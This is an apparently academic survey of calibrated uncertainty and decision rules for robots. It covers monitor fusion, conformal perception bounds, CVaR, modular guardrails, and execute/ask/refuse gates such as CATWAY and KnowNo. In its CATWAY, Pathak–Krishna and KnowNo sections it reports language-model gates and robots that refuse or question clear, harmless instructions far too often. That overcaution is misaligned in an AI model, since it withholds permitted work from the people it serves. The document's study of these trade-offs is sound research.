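The chain rule, which multiplies conditional probabilities, gives an exact answer if the conditional rates are known. Measuring them takes records of the components working together, and a new planner may change the policy's conditional rate even if the policy itself is unchanged. The worst-case limits don't require such records, and they hold however the components' errors depend on each other. They work well as an error budget for a few components with small error rates. For example, if five components each have a 1% error rate, the probability that at least one of them errs is at most 5%.

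A fitted fusion model takes the separate signals as inputs and learns from joint records how to weight them. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) compares fitted models with simple formulas. The researchers used vehicles they had proved safe under two assumptions, which covered things like the starting position and the size of sensor errors. Monitors estimated the probability that each assumption held, and each method combined the two estimates into a confidence that the vehicle would stay safe. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) of each method's safety predictions. The mountain car is a small simulated car too weak to drive straight up a hill, so it has to roll back first to gain speed. The underwater vehicle follows a pipeline.

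| Confidence in safety | ECE, mountain car | ECE, underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.111 |
| Second monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.239 |
| Product of the two | 0.129 | 0.107 |
| Weighted average | 0.223 | 0.188 |
| Fitted logistic regression | 0.129 | 0.079 |
| Sequential Bayesian update | 0.328 | 0.140 |

The first monitor on the mountain car shows why it matters which event a signal predicts. Its ECE was 0.021 for its own assumption but 0.285 for safety, because safety also depended on the other condition.

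The weighted average did worse than the product on both vehicles. If one assumption certainly holds and the other certainly doesn't, an equal average gives 0.5, but the probability that both hold is zero. The logistic regression did as well as the product on one vehicle and better on the other. The Bayesian update was best at separating the underwater vehicle's safe runs from its unsafe ones, with an AUROC of 0.917 against 0.821 for the product, but it was the worst calibrated on the mountain car. The tests covered two small systems with two monitors each, so they don't show which method would suit a robot arm with a dozen signals.

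Ruchkin and colleagues also prove limits on the product's error. The limits require that the assumptions hold or fail independently once the combined confidence is known, along with some milder conditions. If neither monitor is ever off by more than 0.05 and each has a standard deviation of 0.2, the ECE of the product is at most about 0.14 for the two assumptions. The limit for safety is looser, because a vehicle can break an assumption and still be safe.

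### Contracts between components

The proofs in that work use assume-guarantee reasoning, where each component has a contract that guarantees some property as long as stated conditions hold. The designer of the next component can rely on that guarantee without knowing how the first one works. For example, the contract for the camera at the counter might guarantee that it locates the rim of the glass to within 4 millimetres when the gripper is above the rack, and to within 15 millimetres elsewhere. The designer of the arm's controller then knows how much of the rack's one-centimetre margin is left.

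Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, developed a contract of this kind. Their starting point was that a camera's error often depends on where the robot is and what it is doing, as when speed blurs the image. They tested the method on a mountain car that estimates its position from blurred pictures:

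1. Run the car many times with its real controller, and record the true and estimated positions.
2. Divide the track into regions.
3. For each region, find the largest error in each run, and use conformal prediction to set a limit that a new run will rarely exceed there.
4. Compute every state the car could reach if its errors stay within those limits.

With five regions and a 1% chance of exceeding the limit in each, the chance of exceeding at least one limit is at most 5%. At least 95% of runs therefore stay within the computed states, and if none of those states is dangerous, at least 95% of runs are safe.

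The finer contract greatly narrowed the range of the car's possible states. On a track 1.8 units long, a single error limit for all positions left those states spread over as much as 0.939 units. Limits that varied with time reduced this maximum spread to 0.225 units, and separate limits for seven regions reduced it to 0.115. The seven-region calculation took about five times as long as the time-based one because a set of possible states that crosses a boundary between regions splits into branches, and the program has to follow each one.

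Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, let the regions' shares of the 5% budget differ, so that a region with large errors could have a bigger share. This usually made the sets of possible states slightly smaller on the mountain car, though with seven regions it made almost no difference. They also merged similar branches to handle harder problems, including a tenth-scale racing car that steers by laser measurements.

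The contract is valid only for the controller that produced the runs. A different controller would take the car to other places at other speeds, so the recorded errors might no longer be representative. Waite and colleagues leave that case to future work. In the formula, a new controller changes both D and π.

Contracts can also be incompatible. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* describes components that are sound individually but don't form a trustworthy system because their assumptions or interfaces conflict. For example, if the camera's contract holds only for dry glasses and the gripper's holds only for wet ones, both components may have passed every test, but there is no glass for which both contracts hold.

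### When failures differ in severity

Conformal risk control accounts for severity through the losses the engineer assigns, but it limits only their average. Other ways of summarizing an uncertain cost Z in one number, ρ(Z), give more weight to rare, severe outcomes. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) propose six axioms, adapted from finance, that such a summary should satisfy. They treat ρ(Z) as the deposit that a hypothetical agency would require from a robot's owner to cover possible damage.

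| Axiom | Condition | Meaning for the deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | if Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome, ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′) | a robot that never costs more never needs a larger deposit |
| Translation invariance | ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c | a certain extra cost of $10 adds $10 |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(βZ) = βρ(Z) for β ≥ 0 | doubling every cost doubles the deposit |
| Subadditivity | ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) | two robots together need no more than two separate deposits |
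| Comonotone additivity | ρ(Z + Z′) = ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) if Z and Z′ rise and fall together | costs with the same cause get no discount |
| Law invariance | ρ(Z) = ρ(Z′) if Z and Z′ have the same distribution | only the costs and their probabilities matter |

Some popular measures fail these tests, including one that adds the variance of the cost to its average. Majumdar and Pavone apply it to a controller whose cost is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability and to another whose cost is 2, 2, 3 or 4. The first is never worse and sometimes better, but it scores 3.75 against 3.44 for the second because its costs vary more. A robot that minimizes this measure would therefore choose the second controller.

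Value at Risk (VaR) is the lowest cost that the robot exceeds with no more than a chosen probability. Choosing by VaR at 30% favours a controller with a one in five chance of costing ten billion over one whose highest cost is 3, because VaR doesn't reflect how large the costs beyond the cut-off are. A limit on the probability of failure likewise doesn't account for how severe a failure would be.

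Conditional Value at Risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst cases, such as the worst 5%, and it satisfies all six axioms. In the earlier example, the arm has a one in ten chance of setting the glass down crooked and a one in a thousand chance of breaking it against someone's hand. If these cost $1 and $1,000, the 5% VaR is $1 and the 5% CVaR is about $21. If the injury costs $10,000 instead, the VaR is still $1, but the CVaR rises to about $201.

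Subadditivity matters most when signals come from several components. Suppose two unrelated hazards each have a 4% chance of causing $1,000 of damage. Each has a 5% VaR of zero, but the chance that at least one causes damage is 7.8%, so their combined VaR is $1,000, more than the sum of the separate figures. Each has a CVaR of $800, and their combined CVaR is $1,032, below the sum of $1,600. If the hazards always struck together, the combined CVaR would equal that sum. Adding the components' CVaRs therefore gives a safe upper limit even when we don't know how the hazards are related, much as adding error rates gives an upper limit on the chance of any error.

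CVaR also gives some protection against miscalibration. Any measure that satisfies the first four axioms equals the highest average cost over some set of alternative probabilities. For the 5% CVaR, that set lets each outcome be up to twenty times as likely as the robot's estimate. This helps if the robot underestimates the chance of an injury, but not if it estimates that chance as zero.

Majumdar and Pavone question some of their own axioms. Subadditivity makes sense for two robots that can work separately, but they doubt it applies to a humanoid that has to keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target, because it can't do one without the other. They also show that a CVaR limit on the final cost can reject a plan at the start even though the plan would meet the same limit from every state it could reach one step later. Applying the measure at each step and nesting the results avoids this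 contradiction, but the nested number is hard to interpret. Someone also still has to assign a monetary cost to injuries such as a cut hand.

### Separate modules or one learned estimate

Developers could avoid much of this work by training one model on everything the robot senses to predict the final outcome. The model would estimate the probability of the joint event directly. It could learn from the records that steam affects three components at once, and developers would not need to assume independence or accept a range from 0.70 to 0.90.

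*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues against relying on a single learned safeguard. Real-world datasets contain few catastrophes, so the model is trained least on the most serious failures. Tasks and safety requirements also change after training. The paper proposes separate monitors that feed two gates. A decision gate accepts or rejects plans, and an action gate adjusts or blocks motor commands. Every command must pass through the action gate before it reaches the motors.

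Their most useful point for signal design is that monitors shouldn't reduce everything to "lossy scalar scores". They describe a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan and leave the robot holding the pan. If the monitor instead outputs a moving region around the child, with a radius of 1 metre for heat rather than the 0.3 metres needed for an ordinary collision, the action gate can slow the arm and steer around it. The decision gate needs to step in only if the action gate can't keep that distance. Iqbal and Kumar's walking robots provide some evidence for richer interfaces, since they declined fewer missions when they received predicted outcomes and not just a recommended route.

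The same example shows how caution accumulates. If every module applies its own strictest limit, the robot may be unable to act. Similarly, five monitors that each have a 5% false-alarm rate could stop up to a quarter of good attempts. Kim, Chen and colleagues want the modules to coordinate and leave most of the caution to the one that can apply it most precisely.

The paper relies on scenarios like this one and doesn't test modular safeguards against end-to-end ones, so its evidence doesn't justify the word "necessary". The shortage of recorded catastrophes also affects learned modules. The better argument for modules is that after an alarm, the robot can use separate signals with defined events to decide whether to ask about the rack or loosen its grip, which it can't do from a single failure probability of 27%. A learned joint estimate can still be useful in addition to these signals,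 as the logistic regression was for the underwater vehicle, as long as it can't switch off the force limit.

Separate modules aren't necessarily independent, though. Kim, Chen and colleagues concede that a safeguard built on a large pretrained model may share training data with the model it supervises, and so may fail in the same situations. If a planner and its checker each miss 10% of hazards, together they miss 1% if their errors are independent, but up to 10% if their errors overlap. To measure the combined miss rate, an engineer has to run both on the same hazards and count the ones that neither catches.

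## Turning calibrated signals into a decision to continue, ask or stop

Suppose a calibrated signal gives the probability p that the glass will break. Let L be the loss if it breaks, c the cost of intervening, and r the fraction of breakages that the intervention would prevent. Intervening is worthwhile when the expected loss it avoids is greater than its cost:

p × r × L > c, or equivalently p > c / (r × L).

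If a broken glass is a loss of 20, a question is a loss of 1, and asking always prevents the break, the robot should ask whenever the risk of a break is above 5%. If asking prevents the break only half the time, the threshold rises to 10%. The loss from intervening, c, has to include all the harm the intervention might do, such as interrupting the person, delaying the task, and possibly making an arm drop the glass when it stops.

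An engineer can use the same rule to decide whether the robot should act on an alarm. In the earlier example, where 2% of rollouts failed, an alarm from the monitor meant a 27% chance of failure. If every failure is a broken glass, with a loss of 20, the expected loss is 5.4, so the robot should ask for help if asking has a loss of 1 and always prevents the failure. With a better policy that fails in 0.2% of rollouts, an alarm from the same monitor means a 3.5% chance of failure and an expected loss of 0.7. That is less than the loss from asking, so the robot should continue despite the alarm.

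Miscalibration matters only if it changes the decision. With a threshold of 5%, a signal of 30% when the true risk is 50% does no harm, because the robot asks either way. But if the signal is 3% when the true risk is 8%, the robot continues and accepts an expected loss of 1.6 instead of the loss of 1 from asking a question.

### Execute, ask or refuse

With more than two options, the robot can calculate the expected loss of each and choose the lowest. Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, applies this to robots that receive instructions through a language model. CATWAY is a gate, a program that decides whether the robot may act on an instruction. It distinguishes four conditions. A clear instruction has one acceptable reading, and an ambiguous one has several that lead to different actions. An infeasible instruction needs something the robot lacks. An unsafe one breaks a safety rule or comes from someone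 with no authority to give it. The operator assigns a loss to each combination of action and condition:

| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The expected loss of executing is 5 p_ambiguous + 3 p_infeasible + 20 p_unsafe, and that of asking is p_clear + p_infeasible + 2 p_unsafe. Executing is therefore the better choice when

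p_clear > 5 p_ambiguous + 2 p_infeasible + 18 p_unsafe.

If an instruction has probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.03, in the order of the table, the right-hand side is 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.54 = 0.83, so the robot executes. At 0.89, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.04, the right-hand side is 1.01 and the robot asks. A shift of one percentage point changes the decision, but a mistake this close to the boundary adds little expected loss. In the first case, the expected loss is 0.91 for executing and 0.98 for asking.

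The robot refuses an instruction when 4 p_infeasible + 5 p_unsafe is more than 3. If the only doubt is whether the instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot executes it when the probability that it is clear is above 94.7%, refuses when the probability that it is unsafe is above 60%, and asks otherwise.

To get the probabilities, CATWAY has the language model classify the instruction ten times and then rate its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A logistic regression combines the ten votes with the three ratings. Derner fitted it on 432 labelled household instructions and kept it unchanged for every test. The table gives the mean loss per instruction, averaged over six configurations of the language model, which are three small models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B), each with and without a short reasoning step. The new domains are a factory assembly cell and an indoor delivery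 robot, and TRUST-NAV is a set of smart-home instructions by other researchers.

| Method | Household | New domains | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Conformal set rule | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Prompt that states the losses | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Agent with no gate | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Prompt that asks for an action | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.40 |

CATWAY's loss was significantly lower than that of the last three methods in all 18 household comparisons, but in only 9 of 18 in the new domains and 10 of 18 on TRUST-NAV. CATWAY also had the advantage of labelled examples and eleven model outputs per decision, while each of those three methods used no labels and one output. The conformal set rule learned from the same household examples as CATWAY and did about as well outside the household.

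CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions in any configuration. Of its 852 decisions on them, 849 were refusals and three were questions. The conformal rule also executed none, and the prompt that stated the losses executed only four at the first decision, too few for a significant difference from CATWAY. However, CATWAY executed only 72% of the clear, harmless household instructions, compared with 92% for the prompt that simply asked for an action.

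When confidence was based on the votes alone, two of the six configurations never executed a clear instruction in any test. The ten votes were unanimous on 74% to 98% of the calibration instructions, depending on the configuration. Even after ten votes for "clear", the vote-only gate assigns some probability to the other three conditions, based on the calibration data. With these losses, it executes only if p_clear is above about 0.893. For Gemma without reasoning, p_clear was about 0.886 after a unanimous "clear" vote, so the gate asked about every such instruction. This was reasonable in the household data, where 38 of 199 such votes in the test set were wrong. In the new domains, all 42 were right, so the questions were unnecessary. The three ratings prevented this failure in CATWAY because they can differ between two instructions with the same unanimous vote.

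Derner tested decisions about text, using scripted replies instead of human ones. No robot carried out the plans, even in simulation. Derner chose CATWAY from 120 variants by applying a fixed rule to calibration data only, but defined both the variants and the rule after seeing test results, so CATWAY's measured advantage may be somewhat too large.

### When a question is worth its cost

A question has value only if some answer would change what the robot does. *Value of Information* (2026) turns this into a rule for software agents. The agent compares the expected result of acting now with the expected result of acting after the answer, averaged over the possible answers. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

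Suppose the planner assigns a probability of 0.9 to the drying rack and 0.1 to the dishwasher, with a penalty of 5 for a wrong choice and 1 for asking a question. Acting now has an expected penalty of 0.5, so asking isn't worthwhile even if the answer is certain to be correct. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the expected penalty is 1.5, and the robot should ask. If the robot is unsure which bowl to put in the microwave and one of them is metal, the penalty for a mistake might be 100, and a confidence of 0.9 is far too low to act on.

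Some robots ask when they are uncertain, whatever is at stake. The robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) asks when its uncertainty about the person's goal, measured as entropy, exceeds a penalty for interrupting. Entropy is highest when all options are equally likely. If a drying rack has two free slots and the person doesn't care which one the robot uses, entropy over the two slots is at its maximum, but the answer doesn't matter. The paper's interruption penalty is more useful. It is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, so the robot doesn't pester the person.

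The person's answer may also be wrong. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) studies a simulated arm that has just failed and has to choose a repair. The study assigns a cost of 1 to the right repair, 11 to a wrong one including the retry, and 3 to a question. The simulated person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives no useful answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If the robot's own diagnosis is right with probability p, the expected cost is 11 − 10p for acting and 6 − 1.5p for asking, so the robot should ask when p is below 0.59. If the cost of a question falls to 1, this threshold rises to 0.82. If it rises to 10, the robot should never ask.

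The six open vision-language models that Pathak and Krishna tested didn't follow this rule. Three asked every time, whether the penalty for asking was 1 or 10, and one rarely asked even when the penalty was low. The models were small, so larger ones may do better, and the test included only 35 or 36 failures of each type. Still, stating the penalty in a prompt is not a dependable way to set a threshold. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision on measured accuracy rather than the model's stated confidence, which carried no information about whether the diagnosis was right.

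A robot may be able to check its own sensors before asking a person for help. When the arm dropped an object, a classifier could identify the cause from force data 99% of the time, compared with 55% for the best classifier using camera images. The language models, which received the force readings as text, made poorer use of them. Even so, reading them at a penalty of 0.5 was the best option for four of the six models once the penalty for asking a question reached 6. When the simulated person described what had happened in everyday language instead of naming one of the listed causes, one model's accuracy after asking fell from 79% to 54%.

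A question can also burden other people. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention. An agent that looks for the missing information itself leaves that person free to help with the other tasks. In a kitchen with one robot, c may be just the annoyance of an interruption, but when one person supervises ten robots, c also includes the delay to the other nine.

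### Leaving time to respond

The fraction r of breakages that an intervention prevents depends on when the alarm comes. There must be enough time to notice the problem, choose a response and carry it out before the harm happens. A person who has to look up from the vegetables can't catch a falling glass, so r is zero for asking them, however high the monitor's confidence. Tightening the grip at the first slip may still prevent the breakage.

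An early, uncertain alarm can therefore be more useful than a late, more certain one. Suppose that two seconds before a possible break, the risk is 10% and stopping prevents 90% of breaks. Stopping then avoids an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.9 × 20 = 1.8, which outweighs the loss of 1 from stopping. With 0.2 seconds left, the risk may have risen to 90%, but if stopping now prevents only 5% of breaks, it avoids an expected loss of just 0.9. A monitor that waits for stronger evidence will score higher on accuracy but prevent fewer breaks.

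Waiting is sensible while the robot can still intervene just as effectively later. An arm carrying the glass above the counter can take another camera image before it reaches the rack. Once another reading would leave too little time to respond, the robot has to decide with the evidence it has.

### Four foundations for the decision

Methods describe uncertainty in different ways. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, argues that the right description depends on the agent's goal and the information it has about its environment. Four approaches are relevant here.

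| Approach | What it needs | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated probabilities with a loss matrix | probabilities calibrated jointly for all outcomes, and agreed losses | the lowest average loss of any rule that uses only those probabilities |
| Decision calibration | labelled cases and a limited number of actions | a correct estimate of the average loss, and no benefit from acting as if the losses were different |
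| Conformal decision theory | the loss after each decision, and a setting known to be safe | an average loss close to the target in the long run |
| Conformal sets with a worst-case rule | exchangeable labelled cases, agreed losses and a tolerated error rate | a loss no higher than a stated limit in, for example, 95% of cases |

CATWAY belongs to the first approach. Its guarantee depends on full calibration, which is a stricter requirement than calibrating the single-event signals discussed so far. With four conditions, there are 176,851 possible forecasts in whole percentages, and the observed frequencies would have to match every forecast the gate uses. Checking this would take more instructions than anyone will collect. A good fit on 432 examples can make the probabilities useful without establishing the guarantee.

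Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, reduce the problem by counting only those errors that could affect a decision. They call a forecast decision-calibrated if the average loss it predicts equals the average loss that actually occurs:

E[ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p̂))] = E[ℓ(Y, δ(p̂))].

Here p̂ is the forecast, δ is the rule that turns it into an action, and ℓ is the loss. Y is the true condition, and Ŷ is a condition drawn at random from the forecast. The equation must hold for every loss and decision rule in a chosen family.

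For one fixed loss matrix, an engineer can sort the instructions into those the robot executes, those it asks about and those it refuses. If the average forecast in each group matches the frequencies in that group, the predicted loss is correct. This check takes three comparisons instead of 176,851. To cover operators with different loss matrices, the algorithm looks for the grouping with the largest mismatch, corrects the forecasts, and repeats. The data it needs grows polynomially with the number of outcomes and actions, whereas the data needed for full calibration grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

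In a test on images of skin lesions, the model had greatly underestimated the losses its decisions would cause. The method made the model's predicted losses nearly match the actual ones, but the decisions improved only slightly. The benefits were smaller on a task with 1,000 image classes. The guarantee holds on average over all cases, not for any particular glass. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) also shows that decision calibration is computationally inefficient, and Zhao and colleagues rely on an approximation for the search.

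In *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) consider a decision-maker who knows only that a forecast has passed certain calibration tests, and who prepares for the worst situation consistent with them. If the tests include decision calibration, the best policy is to act as if the forecast were true. With weaker tests, the decision-maker should first shift the forecast towards worse outcomes, by an amount the paper shows how to calculate.

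Conformal decision theory does without probabilities. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, adjust a single setting λ, which makes the robot bolder as it rises. After each decision, the robot observes its loss ℓ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and updates the setting:

new λ = λ + η(ε − ℓ),

where ε is the target loss and η is the size of the adjustment. With a target of 5%, one total failure cancels the effect of nineteen harmless attempts. The average loss after t decisions is at most

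ε + ((λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K)/t,

where λ₁ is the starting value and λ_safe is a setting that brings the average loss down to the target within K steps. The K allows for the fact that even a cautious robot can't always change course immediately. If λ starts at 1, λ_safe is 0, η is 0.1 and K is 5, the bound is 20% after 100 decisions and 6.5% after 1,000.

This holds even if conditions change in the worst possible way, and the robot needs to know only the loss from what it actually did, not what would have happened without an intervention. In a simulated factory, the method adjusted the speed of a conveyor belt and kept failed grasps at or below 5%, doing as well as a controller that knew the best speed in advance. In a simulation with recorded pedestrians, the robot crossed a busy area in 16 to 20 seconds, against 25 to 27 for a planner that avoided conformal prediction regions. But with the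 smallest adjustment size, it reacted too slowly and hit a pedestrian. In the other three runs, where the target was an average distance of two metres, the robot still came within about 1.3 metres of a pedestrian.

The method also finds the right level of caution by making mistakes. It reduces caution slightly after every harmless attempt, until losses occur about as often as the target allows. This is acceptable for setting the speed of a conveyor belt, or when a mistake means an occasional crooked glass, but it should not be used to tune a robot's behaviour near a person's hands.

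The fourth approach comes from *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same four researchers. The robot forms a set of outcomes that contains the true one with, say, 95% probability, and chooses the action whose worst result within that set is least bad. They prove that with a well-designed set, this is the best policy for an agent that wants the lowest limit on its loss that holds in 95% of cases, which means it optimizes Value at Risk (VaR), as described in the previous section. KnowNo, Ren and colleagues' method for robots that ask for help, also uses conformal sets, but it doesn't weigh the losses.

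The first example instruction had probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.03, so the set "clear or ambiguous" has a probability of 95%. Within that set, CATWAY's losses are at most 5 for executing, 4 for refusing and 1 for asking. The robot therefore asks, although executing has the lower expected loss. If the operator tolerates a 10% error rate, the set shrinks to "clear" and the robot executes. It would execute even if the loss from executing an unsafe instruction were 20,000, because the 3% chance of that lies outside the set. Majumdar and Pavone describe this weakness of VaR. It means that a "risk-averse" robot can disregard rare injuries. The tolerated error rate has to be smaller than the probability of the harm that the operator wants to avoid.

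Kiyani and colleagues tested the approach on chest X-rays. A rule that maximized expected benefit selected no action in over 60% of COVID-19 cases. Their rule reduced this to below 10%, while lowering the average benefit by less than 5%. But the result depends partly on their table of benefits, in which a missed COVID-19 case scored only 10 points below correct treatment. With a larger penalty, the first rule would also have missed fewer cases. If the losses are realistic, expected loss is the better basis for most of the robot's choices, because it accounts for how bad rare outcomes are. Conformal sets are more useful when the probabilities are hard to trust but the calibration cases resemble the new ones.

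### When no one agrees on the costs

One objection is that nobody knows how large a loss to assign to a cut hand, and the robot's owner and the person at the counter may disagree. Derner calls the loss matrix a stated preference and did not ask the operators of any real robot for their preferences. Kiyani and colleagues also leave the effect of wrongly specified benefits to future work.

A risk threshold still implies a judgement about how bad the harm is compared with asking a question, even if nobody states it. An engineer who makes the robot ask when the risk exceeds 5% is treating the harm as 20 times as bad as a question, assuming the question always prevents the harm. Someone who thinks the harm is 1,000 times as bad should want a threshold of 0.1%. Stating the ratio at least lets the person who could be hurt challenge it.

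Often the parties don't need to agree on exactly how much worse a failure is than a stop. With the monitor from the earlier example, an alarm means a 27% risk and no alarm means about 0.2%. If stopping always prevents the failure, the robot should stop at an alarm when a failure is at least 4 times as bad as a stop, and continue without an alarm when a failure is less than about 460 times as bad. Someone who thinks a failure is 10 times as bad and someone who thinks it is 300 times as bad can therefore accept the same rule. If someone puts it at 10,000 times, the monitor isn't good enough, and the robot should not make that movement near a person.

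CATWAY's mean loss in the new domains stayed between 0.05 and 0.09 when Derner varied the loss for executing an unsafe instruction from 5 to 100, and the probabilities needed no refitting. The loss for asking a question mattered more. With that loss halved, CATWAY beat the three simpler methods in only 8 of 18 comparisons on TRUST-NAV.

The designer of a component may have to supply a signal before anyone has assigned values to the outcomes. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a measure for this case called the calibration decision loss, which is the most that anyone could lose by trusting the signal in any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) introduces a related measure that also limits the harm to any later decision-maker and that engineers can estimate from a modest sample. These limits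 grow with the range of payoffs, though. A calibration decision loss of 0.01 means a loss of at most 0.2 when the payoffs span 20, but up to 100 when an injury counts as 10,000.

When harm could be severe, it is safer to rule out some options before comparing expected losses. One variant of CATWAY forbids execution whenever the probability that the instruction is unsafe exceeds a cap, regardless of the expected losses. The cap changed the mean loss by at most 0.004 per instruction in every test. A fixed force limit at the rim of the glass works the same way. Someone still has to choose the cap and the limit, and if they are strict the robot will sometimes leave the glass on the counter, but assigning a low loss to injuries in the loss matrix can't override either of them.

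## Experiments on planners: confidence that the instruction and plan are right

The planner at the counter gave the drying rack a score of 0.9 and the dishwasher 0.07. Whether the robot should ask depends on how often an option scored that low is what the person wanted. KnowNo (Ren et al., 2023) estimates this from recorded instructions, and several later methods extend it.

### KnowNo

The method has four steps:

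1. Collect 400 scenarios, each with an instruction, a text description of the scene and the step the person really wanted.
2. For each scenario, have the language model write and score its multiple-choice options, as in the earlier example with the two racks, and record the score of the right one.
3. Sort the 400 scores and choose a conformal cut-off near the bottom. For an average error rate of 15%, it would be the 60th lowest.
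4. In a new scenario, keep every option that scores at least as high as the cut-off. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose, and the person stops the robot if the right step isn't among them.

With a cut-off of 0.05, both racks would remain and the robot would ask. With a cut-off of 0.10, it would put the glass on the drying rack without asking.

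That 15% is an average over all possible calibration sets, so Ren and colleagues make the cut-off stricter to be 99% sure that the one from their particular 400 scenarios keeps the error rate below 15%. They aim for an error rate of about 11%, which moves the cut-off to roughly the 44th lowest score.

In tasks with several steps, each step depends on the one before, so the steps are not exchangeable. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole sequences. It gives each recorded sequence the lowest score among its correct steps, then applies the resulting cut-off at every step of a new task. The 15% error limit then covers the whole task.

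The robot is guaranteed to complete at least 85% of new tasks if the new scenarios come from the same source as the recorded ones, the text describes the objects correctly, the person answers correctly, and the arm succeeds at every step the planner chooses. The guarantee holds even when the scores are poor. When Ren and colleagues switched the language model from PaLM-2L to GPT-3.5, which picked the letters D and E too often, the plan was still right 87% of the time, but the robot would have needed help in 86% of scenarios, up from 67%.

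Ren and colleagues first tested KnowNo in simulation, where an arm moved blocks and bowls in response to vague instructions, such as to move "a few" blocks. With a target of 85%, KnowNo came closer to the target overall than five alternatives, including asking the model directly whether it was certain. The table shows two experiments on physical robots. In one, an arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which the planner knew. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen picked up objects and put them in drawers or bins. Simple Set uses the same scores as KnowNo but adds options, highest first, until their total score passes a limit. Ren and colleagues tuned that limit so both methods had the same plan success in simulation.

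| Experiment and method | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Trials with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food, Simple Set | tuned to match | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food, no help | none | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | tuned to match | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | none | 62% | 51% | 0% |

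KnowNo met its targets for the plan, but largely because people answered so many questions. The robot needed help in 92% of sorting trials, so it wasn't very autonomous, although many of the instructions in those trials were ambiguous by design.

As with Iqbal and Kumar's walking robots, the guarantee doesn't limit how often the robot is wrong when it acts without asking. In the kitchen, the robot acted without asking in 33 of every 100 trials and had a wrong plan in 13 of every 100. If all 13 were among those 33, it would be wrong in 39% of the trials where it didn't ask, and the 85% guarantee would still hold. The true figure is probably lower, since in some of the failures the robot will have asked but not offered the right option.

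### Asking the right question

*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fernández Fisac, 2024) measures how often the robot was wrong when it was certain (the overstep rate) and how often it asked a question when the instruction was clear (the overask rate). It also counts questions that include bad options. If someone asks for a soda and the robot offers Coke, Sprite or an apple, KnowNo's success measure counts this as correct because the right drink is on the list.

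The method gives the language model worked examples to reason from. For each of 400 training tasks, a person marks the acceptable options and the model writes an explanation of why they are acceptable. When a new instruction arrives, the program finds the three most similar tasks and adds their explanations to the prompt. The model then lists its options, explains which ones fit, and scores them. As in KnowNo, a conformal cut-off determines which options remain.

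The tests with GPT-4 Turbo used 200 ordinary household instructions and 200 in which safety mattered. Some of the safety instructions become clear once the robot considers safety, such as when it must choose a metal or a plastic bowl for the microwave. Others stay ambiguous, such as when the choice is between plastic and ceramic and either bowl would do. Liang and colleagues report higher success and safety than earlier planners, and fewer unnecessary questions at the same guaranteed success rate. The drop in questions makes sense because a conformal cut-off can be higher when the right option rarely gets a low score, and a higher cut-off leaves fewer wrong options on the list.

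The third kind of test instruction is clear but unsafe, such as "put the metal bowl in the microwave." A planner may be 99% sure what the person wants, and be right, but it should still not carry out the instruction. Adding safety examples helps only if the people who label the calibration tasks mark the unsafe option as wrong, and the score then combines intent with safety. CATWAY keeps the two apart by giving unsafe instructions their own probability.

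### Limiting the number of questions

People may not want to answer many questions from a robot, even good ones. *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction* (Lidard, Pham and colleagues, 2024) presents risk-calibrated interactive planning (RCIP), a method that lets the user set two limits on the robot, for example acting wrongly in at most 20% of tasks and asking a question in at most 10%.

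RCIP predicts the person's possible intentions and works out the best action for each. It then adds up the scores of the intentions that lead to the same action. A robot that can't tell whether a bin is for "vegetables" or "produce" doesn't need to ask where the carrot goes, since it would use the same bin either way.

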